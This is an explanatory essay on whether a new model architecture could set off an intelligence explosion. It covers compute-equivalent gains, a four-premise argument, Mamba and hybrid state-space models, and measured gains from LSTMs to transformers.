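# Whether a New Model Architecture Could Trigger a Rapid Intelligence Explosion

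## The claim and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Most versions of the idea don't specify what kind of improvement the systems would make, but one holds that the trigger would be a new model architecture, meaning a new arrangement of the computations inside a model. The dominant architecture since 2017 has been the transformer, which uses an operation called attention to process each token of text (a word or a piece of a word) with information taken directly from earlier tokens. People who make the architecture argument suspect that something much better exists, that AI systems will help to find or exploit it, and that the gain will then lead to further gains. An early prompt for the argument was Mamba, a 2023 alternative to the transformer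 that keeps a fixed-size summary of the text it has processed.

### Measuring an improvement

A language model consists of an architecture and a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens slightly more probable. The average error of these predictions is the pretraining loss. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw pretrained model compresses text and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

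Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is a realistic size: most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

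Researchers can price an invention in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the price a compute-equivalent gain: how many times more training compute the old method would need to do as well as the new one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with $10^{25}$ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and newer methods, and it calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is

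$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In Davidson's case, it rose tenfold in a year because training compute grew by a factor of 3 and software efficiency by a factor of 3.3.

As a baseline, Ho and colleagues estimated from more than 200 language model evaluations that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year from all pretraining improvements combined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports higher estimates but describes them as broadly consistent with earlier work.

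An invention's compute-equivalent gain can vary with the amount of compute used and with how performance is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. If $f$ is constant, a university laboratory and a leading company get the same gain from the invention. If $f$ rises with $C$, the gain is scale-dependent, so an architecture can show little benefit in a small test and a large benefit in a large one. Davidson's example, again with made-up numbers, is a technique with a gain of 1.1 times at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times at $10^{25}$. A gain calculated from loss misses any improvement that appears only after reinforcement learning, and if the old method could never reach the new performance with any amount of compute,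 the ratio has no finite value.

### What counts as architecture

Architecture is one part of what Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call "software" in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use the term for nearly everything that is not computer hardware, including the training algorithm, data, prompting, and scaffolding (programs around a trained model that, for example, let it use a web browser or chain several models together). Architecture is also separate from scale, since doubling a transformer's parameters and training text leaves its architecture unchanged.

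The test for an architectural gain is to change only the arrangement of computations, keep the data, training method and compute constant, and measure any improvement. This is a little messy in practice because each architecture has its own best settings. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each family of models before comparing them. They also use "algorithm" to mean both architecture and training recipe, so their figures for algorithmic progress don't measure architecture alone.

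The distinction between a new architecture and techniques applied after initial training matters because those techniques can improve a model substantially at little cost. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques and found that most raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Someone who attributes an AI system's abrupt improvement to a new architecture may well be mistaken.

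Reasoning models, which spread from 2024, write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links them to a clear break in the trend, and ties that break to heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at the time of use, and the reasoning tokens themselves. None of these needs a new arrangement of computations. A company can turn an ordinary transformer into a reasoning model, so reasoning models are not an architecture shift, even though they changed what AI can do. Their abilities also depend on how many tokens they use, not only on their training compute. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent solved each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, and found that the number grew with the time the task takes a person.

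Mixture-of-experts models change the architecture by rearranging the computations, but it is doubtful whether they are an architecture shift, meaning a replacement or major alteration of the dominant design. In a "dense" transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many smaller networks, the experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can hold far more parameters without a matching rise in operations. (In the formula for training compute, $N$ then counts only the parameters each token uses.) The model still uses attention, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 2 times, a figure they took from the literature. That is about eight months of ordinary progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. By contrast, when transformers displaced LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time, the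 whole way of handling a sequence changed.

An architecture that needs less compute to generate each token also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many trial answers during that stage. A gain from architecture can therefore later be counted as an improvement in training method.

### From Good's argument to three kinds of explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The well-known version is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity,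 an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The argument establishes that machine intelligence would increase, but gives little indication of how fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one 5 points better, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore recast the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves by using its earlier improvements in design work.

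Later writers also set a lower threshold than Good did. For Eth and Davidson, it is an AI system that can do every task in AI research and development, even if it does worse at other things. The related term "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed threshold. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also applies the term to cases where people still do almost all the work, a looser meaning under which recursive self-improvement has been happening for years.

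Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that AI will automate them in that order. The first type of explosion involves only the software loop, the second adds chip technology, and the third adds chip production. The table gives the authors' rough estimates of the probability that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the work, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

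| Kind of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in the newest loop | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research on AI software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Also the research behind better chips | Many months to bring a technology into factories and print chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Also building and running chip factories, down to the mining | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

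The architecture argument is about the software explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. This makes it alarming, because nobody has to wait for new factories to be built. An architecture that ran well only on chips nobody had yet made would be an exception, because software that must be developed together with new hardware has much longer delays.

### A jump, a faster rate and a rising rate

People use "acceleration" for at least three different outcomes. Take software whose efficiency triples every year, so that it improves 27-fold in three years.

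- A one-off jump of ten times puts it about two years ahead of schedule. It then stays about two years ahead, improving at the old pace.
- A lasting faster rate might mean a ninefold gain every year.
- A rising rate might mean a threefold gain in the first year, ninefold in the second, 27-fold in the third and 81-fold in the fourth.

Only the rising rate counts as an intelligence explosion here. In this example, the faster rate and the rising rate both produce a 729-fold improvement after three years, so they are hard to tell apart from a short record. After four years, the improvement is about 6,600-fold at the faster rate and about 59,000-fold at the rising rate.

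Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI found that, on three of its four measures, reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast, but several continuously accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. A comparison of two dates cannot show whether that rate will keep rising. The underlying evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

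A growth rate can rise without approaching infinity. Forethought's 2026 analysis distinguishes this from growth that would reach a vertical asymptote on some finite date. Such growth would require a generation time that shrinks rapidly towards zero, where generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

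1. An architecture with a very large advantage over the transformer exists, and researchers can reach it.
2. AI systems help to find it, or to exploit it, sooner than people would alone.
3. The gain feeds back into AI research strongly enough to outrun diminishing returns.
4. Computing power, experiments and training time do not hold the loop back.

Therefore a new architecture could trigger a software intelligence explosion.

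The feedback in premise 3 could work in three ways. If a new architecture lets a model run on a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many automated researchers. If it makes the model more capable, each of those researchers does better work, and if it shortens training, the next generation arrives sooner. The feedback weakens as the easy discoveries run out and as researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The usual measure of this balance is the returns to software research, $r$, defined as the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. A fully automated loop accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

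A tenfold gain in efficiency does not by itself change $r$. If $r$ is below 1, the gain would produce a burst of progress that fades. To trigger an intelligence explosion, a new architecture must either make AI systems capable of doing the research themselves when $r$ is already above 1, or open up enough new improvements to raise $r$.

Premise 1 is also the one that a general software explosion does not require. Eth and Davidson explicitly base their argument on business-as-usual improvements feeding back into research, not on discontinuous jumps in capability, so refuting premise 1 would not refute their argument. Evidence that AI research will soon speed itself up is also not evidence that a much better architecture remains to be found. The two main obstacles they identify, both of which fall under premise 4, are that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel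 and that training each new generation could take months.

The premises are also not independent. AI researchers good enough to make premise 3 true would make premise 2 very likely, and an architecture that trains quickly would make premise 4 more likely. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance therefore can't just multiply them to get a 6% chance that all four are true.

Faster progress without an explosion requires much less. A one-off jump requires premise 1, someone (human or AI) to find the architecture, and enough computing power to train a large model with it, but not premises 2 or 3. A lasting faster rate does not require premise 1, since AI systems that help with all kinds of research would be enough. It requires only a weak form of premise 4, in which chip shortages may reduce the speed-up but do not cancel it. It also does not require premise 3 if something outside the loop,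 such as a growing supply of chips, keeps making up for diminishing returns. This weaker result could still be dangerous. Forethought's 2026 analysis gives the example of a steady tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade's worth of progress at the human pace each year.

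## What Mamba changed in how models process text

Mamba gave premise 1 some early plausibility because it was a working alternative to the transformer that did about as well on language. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) set out to remove the computational burden that attention imposes on long texts. The benefit depends on how large that burden was and on what a model gives up to avoid it.

### What attention costs

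A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For token $i$, leaving out a scaling constant,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

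Attention does not compress the text. If "Harry Potter" appeared 10,000 tokens ago and "Harry" has just appeared again, two layers of attention are enough to find the earlier name and retrieve "Potter" exactly.

A text of $L$ tokens needs about $L^2/2$ comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. When the model generates text, it also has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory. This key-value cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

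The quadratic term adds little computation for short texts. A transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, so it does about $24d^2$ operations on each token regardless of the text's length. Attending to $t$ earlier tokens adds about $4dt$ operations. The two amounts are equal at $t = 6d$, which is about 25,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. Averaged over a training text of 4,096 tokens, attending to earlier tokens adds only about 8%, so the formula $C \approx 6ND$ can leave it out. An architecture that only removed the quadratic term would therefore save little computation in pretraining on short texts, but a great deal on a text of a million tokens.

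### A summary that updates itself

Mamba reads a text in order and keeps a summary, called the state, which it updates at each token. The layer splits each token's vector into thousands of channels. Within one channel, the rule is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state (a list of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is usually 16 in the original paper) and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ determines what it writes into the state, and $C_t$ determines what it reads out.

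Earlier state space models, including Gu's own S4, used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token. This made them fast to train but unable to keep or drop a word based on what it was. Gu and Dao tested this limitation with a task in which a model must reproduce 16 meaningful tokens scattered at random through thousands of meaningless ones. A Mamba-style network reached 56% accuracy with S4's fixed terms and 99.8% with terms that depended on the input.

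They call this dependence selectivity. Small learned functions of the current token produce $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$, and then $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned negative number for each entry of the state. A large step pushes $A_t$ towards 0, which wipes the old state, and a small one leaves it near 1, which preserves it. In the simplest case the state is a single number and the rule reduces to

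$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the state is 5 and the next input is 9. If the token is a filler such as "um", the network can set $g_t$ near 0 and the state stays at 5. At $g_t = 1$ the state becomes 9 and the past is gone, and at $g_t = 0.25$ it becomes 6.

Selectivity ruled out the shortcut that had made S4 fast to train, and computing the states one after another would waste a chip that does thousands of operations at once. But each update is linear, so two of them collapse into one update of the same form:

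$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + B_1 x_1) + B_2 x_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2)$$

In a parallel scan, a chip merges the updates for tokens 1 and 2, tokens 3 and 4, and so on simultaneously, then merges the merged pairs. A text of 1,024 tokens takes 10 rounds to reach the final state, and a second pass of similar length computes the states in between. LSTMs apply a nonlinear function to their state at every step, so their updates don't merge this way.

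Mamba was also fast because its code was designed for the hardware. Gu and Dao kept the large intermediate states in the chip's small, fast memory instead of writing them to its slower main memory. Their scan ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard implementation, and beyond about 2,000 tokens it was faster than the best attention code they knew of.

### The memory saved

Take a transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is a normal shape for a model of 8 billion parameters. With full attention and 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), every token adds one key and one value per layer:

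$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB}$$

At 100,000 tokens the cache is about 52 GB, for a single conversation. A Mamba model of similar size has 64 layers, since two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, and an inner width of 8,192. With a state size of 16 it holds

$$64 \times 8{,}192 \times 16 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 17 \text{ MB}$$

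and it holds the same 17 MB after ten tokens or ten million.

That is a ratio of about 3,000, but it overstates Mamba's advantage, because few recent transformers store so much. Attention divides each layer's work among several "heads", and in grouped-query attention several query heads share one set of keys and values. Going from 32 sets to 8 cuts the 52 GB to 13 GB. Sliding-window attention also reduces storage, by having a layer attend only to the last few thousand tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the storage for one layer at 32,000 tokens as 512 MiB with full attention, 128 MiB with grouped queries, and 16 MiB with grouped queries and a window of 4,096 tokens. The paper's fixed-state layer needs about 1 MiB.

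Mamba's state has also grown. Its 2024 successor, Mamba-2, restricts $A_t$ to a single number shared across the state. A chip can then do most of the computation as matrix multiplication, its fastest operation, so larger states add less computing time. At a state size of 128, a 56-layer model's state takes up about 117 MB.

Mamba uses less memory per conversation, so a chip can serve more conversations at once. Mainly because of this, its generation throughput was four to five times that of a similar-sized transformer in Gu and Dao's measurements.

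### How good the models were

Gu and Dao trained models of about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared the loss at each size. One baseline was a transformer built like GPT-3. The other, Transformer++, had later refinements to the architecture and a better training recipe, including higher learning rates. Mamba was the first attention-free model to match Transformer++, so in the previous section's terms, its compute-equivalent gain over a good transformer was about 1.

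The paper is better known for another result, that Mamba matched transformers twice its size. This came from comparing Mamba with publicly released models, chiefly Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. On a set of common-sense and reading tasks, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3%, against 59.1% for the Pythia of the same size and 61.7% for one with 6.9 billion parameters. Both results can be true, but the twofold size advantage is over Pythia, and the scaling comparison gives no reason to expect it over Transformer++. Part of the gap with Pythia may come from the training recipe, since Gu and Dao found that a better recipe alone improved a rival architecture a lot.

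Even Transformer++ might not have been the best baseline available. In *Mamba-Palooza*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz pointed out that companies keep many of their methods secret and that readers can't tell how hard researchers worked on the baseline. Gu and Dao also acknowledged that their models were small and that larger ones might compare less well.

Researchers led by a team at the chip company NVIDIA ran the larger test, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024). They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The three models were about equal on five common language tasks. With five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while Mamba scored 28% and Mamba-2 scored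 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The three models had similar knowledge. When the researchers removed the lettered options and scored each model on the probability it gave to the text of each answer, the three came within about a point of one another. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that the Mamba models scored lower with the lettered options because they had trouble linking the content of an answer to its letter, which requires moving information between places in the prompt. More training mostly fixed this, and after 3.5 trillion tokens Mamba-2 trailed by only 1.4 points.

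### Copying and exact recall

Longer training did not fix another weakness. Waleffe and colleagues gave each model a phone book in its prompt and asked for one person's number. The transformer answered almost perfectly with phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text in its training, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the state held an approximate version of the entry.

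A fixed-size state has to fail at this kind of task eventually. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove it with a counting argument. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. If the vocabulary has $D$ tokens, there are $D^L$ possible texts of length $L$, and once $D^L$ exceeds $2^b$, some different texts must lead to the same state. The model can't reproduce both of them. For random text the error rate is therefore at least

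$$1 - \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

which is close to 1 as soon as the text contains a few more bits than the state. They also construct a two-layer transformer that copies texts whose length is exponential in its number of heads. It looks for the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputs whatever came next.

The theorem doesn't explain a failure at 500 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba models had a state size of 128, which in principle gave their states room for more than 50 million tokens from their vocabulary. They failed because training had not taught them to use that room for exact storage. Jelassi and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained small models to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy on longer ones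 dropped to zero almost immediately.

Mamba handled much longer texts in the original Mamba paper, but on a task where the model can identify which token will matter as it reads and discard everything else. Gu and Dao trained a tiny Mamba on the "Harry Potter" type of recall with texts of 256 tokens, and it still worked perfectly at a million tokens, while no other method went beyond twice the training length. With a phone book, the model can't identify which number it will need as it reads. When Waleffe and colleagues specified the person before the phone book, accuracy improved but still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

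Jelassi and colleagues also found that Pythia models were much better than Mamba models of similar size at looking up phone numbers, even though Mamba had lower loss on ordinary text. Mamba would therefore have scored better on a compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss, which would not have reflected its weakness at lookup.

### Mixing the two

Waleffe and colleagues then added back some attention layers. They trained small models with different proportions of attention and found the lowest loss when about 8% of layers used it. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid model had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 MLP layers (ordinary layers that process each token separately). Trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens as the transformer, it did better on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. It used the chips about as efficiently as the transformer in training, and the researchers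 predicted that it would generate tokens up to eight times as fast on long texts. There was little difference on short texts.

The recall problem largely went away too. A hybrid extended to long texts looked up numbers without error in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens, although hybrids had trouble with some questions that drew on several documents. At 100,000 tokens, this model stores about 1.7 GB, compared with 52 GB for the full-attention transformer. Grouped-query attention accounts for a factor of 4 in that reduction, and having 4 attention layers instead of 32 accounts for most of the rest.

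NVIDIA later built its Nemotron models this way. Nemotron-H kept attention in about 8% of its layers, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). Its successors combine Mamba-2 with mixture-of-experts layers and only "a select few" attention layers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the smallest of these, which has 52 layers and 31.6 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.2 billion. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training it took roughly $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so hybrids have now worked at more than a thousand times the training compute of Gu and Dao's largest language model.

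Alibaba's Qwen models are also hybrids, but they use a different fixed-state layer called Gated DeltaNet. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) counts ten full-attention layers in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and six in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) attributes part of the larger Super model's speed advantage over a comparable Qwen model to having fewer attention layers, because memory per request then grows more slowly as an AI agent's session gets longer. But updating the state of Mamba layers also takes a large share of the resources used for each request, especially when the software drafts several tokens ahead and has to save a state for each.

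Gated DeltaNet uses its state as a table of keys and values. Before it writes a new value, it erases some of what was already stored under that key, whereas Mamba-2 can only shrink the whole state. A variant of Gated DeltaNet can also reverse the sign of a stored value, which Mamba cannot do. This is useful for parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, because the obvious method is to flip a stored sign at each 1. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a number between 0 and 1, which never changes the sign, and it does no better than chance on such tasks.

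Olmo Hybrid, which uses the sign-flipping variant as its fixed-state layer, provides the best evidence so far on training compute. Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced its sliding-window attention layers, which made up three-quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers. They kept nearly everything else the same. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer training tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.

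| Hybrid | Fixed-state and attention layers | Matched transformer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model of Waleffe and colleagues | 24 Mamba-2, 4 attention | Yes | 2.65 points higher on 12 tasks |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B of Merrill and colleagues | 3 Gated DeltaNet per attention layer | Nearly | Same loss with 35% fewer tokens |
| 120B model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) | Mostly Mamba-2, few attention | No | Up to 2.2 times the throughput of GPT-OSS-120B, with higher accuracy |
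| 550B model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Mostly Mamba-2, few attention | No | 5 times the throughput of other leading open models, with equal accuracy |

The two Nemotron results don't isolate the effect of the architecture's sequence layers. Those models also have a new kind of mixture-of-experts layer and a method for predicting several tokens at once, and they were trained on different data than their competitors.

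On a standard long-text test, Olmo Hybrid scored 85 against Olmo 3's 71 at 64,000 tokens but did slightly worse at 4,000. More than half of the difference at 64,000 tokens came from a change in how the model handles positions. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also offers contrary evidence on loss. It compared seven architectures at up to about half a billion parameters and found that the loss curves of all the hybrids nearly coincided with that of full attention. The hybrids differed in long-text ability when training data was scarce, but those differences shrank as the data increased. The gain at 7 billion parameters may depend on scale, or on the particular layer or baseline, and one pair of large models isn't enough to tell which.

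Pure state space models have improved too. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the state rotate as well as shrink. Half a turn flips the state's sign, which lets Mamba-3 solve parity. During generation, a chip spends much of its time moving the state in and out of memory while its arithmetic units sit idle, so Mamba-3 can do up to four times as much arithmetic per token at about the same speed. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 2.2 points above a transformer on average and matched Mamba-2's loss with a state half the size.

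### What people concluded from Mamba

Labenz was among the first to argue publicly that Mamba mattered, in a two-hour monologue in December 2023, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. He later said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The State Space Model Revolution, with Albert Gu* that he had declared the transformer's era over and an era of mixed architectures begun. He argued that designers now had two strong building blocks instead of one, and could combine attention, which is good at working with everything in its context, with a selective state, which is good at carrying a compressed past forward.

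Some writers on AI safety developed this into a prediction that developers would combine attention with newer components rather than replace it. Attention stores everything, which puts it at one extreme of a trade-off, and such a component should remain useful in almost any design. Companies had also invested heavily in chips, software and know-how for transformers. A more ambitious version of the prediction held that about five kinds of block, combined with conventional algorithms and tools, would be enough for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and that such a system would be within a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency. If that were right, premise 1 would be nearly false, because only about one tenfold improvement would be left to find. However, the estimate was not based on any measurement. Others expected a future architecture so different that findings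 about today's models would not apply to it.

Those who favored mixing Mamba with attention were right on the narrower prediction. This was less obvious in 2023, because Gu and Dao had found that alternating the two worked only slightly better than Mamba alone. Gu came to agree with Labenz. In their interview, he called the two mechanisms complementary and doubted that a pure state space model could recover all of attention's abilities.

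Gu and Dao's Mamba matched a strong transformer's loss with a very different mechanism, and several kinds of hybrid have since done the same. Labenz himself remarked that in AI "multiple different approaches turn out to work similarly well". If architecture were what limited models, such different designs should not perform so similarly. A natural explanation is that they share another bottleneck, in compute, training data or the method of learning from it. A new architecture would then run into the same limit.

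I find in the evidence only partial support for this.

 

Architecture clearly mattered below a certain standard. In Gu and Dao's tests, making the state selective reduced a Mamba network's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from about 10.5 to 8.7, while swapping one non-selective layer for another changed almost nothing. Designs therefore seem to reach parity with the transformer once they can pick out information by its content. There is also a selection effect, because researchers scale up and publicise the alternatives that match the transformer and abandon the rest. The designs that reached parity have a lot in common, including the way they learn and the task of predicting the next token, so their agreement is weak evidence about an architecture that differs from all of them.

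### Better models or cheaper long texts

Mamba mainly reduced the compute and memory needed to process long sequences. It matched a good transformer's loss for the same training compute and generated text several times faster with far less memory, but it was worse at exact recall. Capability per unit of training compute improved later, with hybrid models, by a factor of 1.5 to 2 according to the best measurement. That equals five to eight months of ordinary progress at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated. The improvement came more than two years after the Mamba paper and used a different fixed-state layer.

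Hybrids' more efficient generation may matter more to the architecture argument than their lower loss. AI agents doing research run long sessions, where hybrids have the largest efficiency advantage, and reinforcement learning becomes more efficient too. Five times the throughput at equal accuracy would multiply research effort once, which would support premise 3 without making premise 1 true.

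## How much past changes of architecture were worth

The hybrids' gain of 1.5 to 2 times is small next to the gain the transformer may have brought when it replaced LSTMs. That earlier change is the main historical evidence for premise 1, because it is the only architecture shift in language models that researchers have measured in any detail. Published figures for the gain range from about 7 times to several hundred times. At the ordinary pace of progress, 2.8 times a year, the low figure equals nearly two years and the high one between five and six.

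Gundlach and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much past changes of architecture were worth. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues, who had extrapolated their eight-month halving time to a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues count this gain from 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues count it from 2012. Nobody had observed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that no two models in their data were even 10,000 times apart. Their method also could not attribute the total to particular inventions.

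### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and leave the rest unchanged. They measured how much training compute each altered version of a small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components gave little gain. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from rescaling the numbers that enter each block of the network instead of those that leave it. AdamW, the usual procedure for adjusting the parameters, gave a gain of 1.67 times over a simpler one. A newer way to encode each token's position gave 1.44 times, and a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) gave 1.17 times. The choice of learning rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

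The combined gain from these changes was also smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components set back to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the separately measured gains implied that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest that the old components work well together, as do the modern ones, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than it did in its own time. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 times, while the measured gain was 7.9 times.

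The experiments did not test mixture-of-experts layers, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) or better data. Even including generous estimates from the literature for all three, the total gain at this scale was about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### How a gain grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the best loss each design reached for a given amount of compute:

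$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ the training compute. The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted values were $A = 86.2$ and $\alpha = 0.093$ for the modern transformer, and $A = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$ for the LSTM.

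Suppose a transformer with compute $C_T$ and an LSTM with compute $C_L$ reach the same loss. Then

$$39.7\,C_L^{-0.067} = 86.2\,C_T^{-0.093}$$

and solving for the ratio of the two gives

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \;\propto\; C_T^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by $10^{0.39}$, or about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power of $C_T$ would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

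The measured gaps fit this. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the reducible part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5, so the gap grew by a factor of about 3.7. By the fitted curve, the transformer needs about 27 times as much compute for the second target as for the first, and $27^{0.39}$ is about 3.6, close to the measured growth in the gap.

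The retro transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close enough to the modern one's 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant across scales. In these experiments, six years of improvements to the transformer barely changed how it scaled, while switching from the LSTM to the transformer changed scaling a lot.

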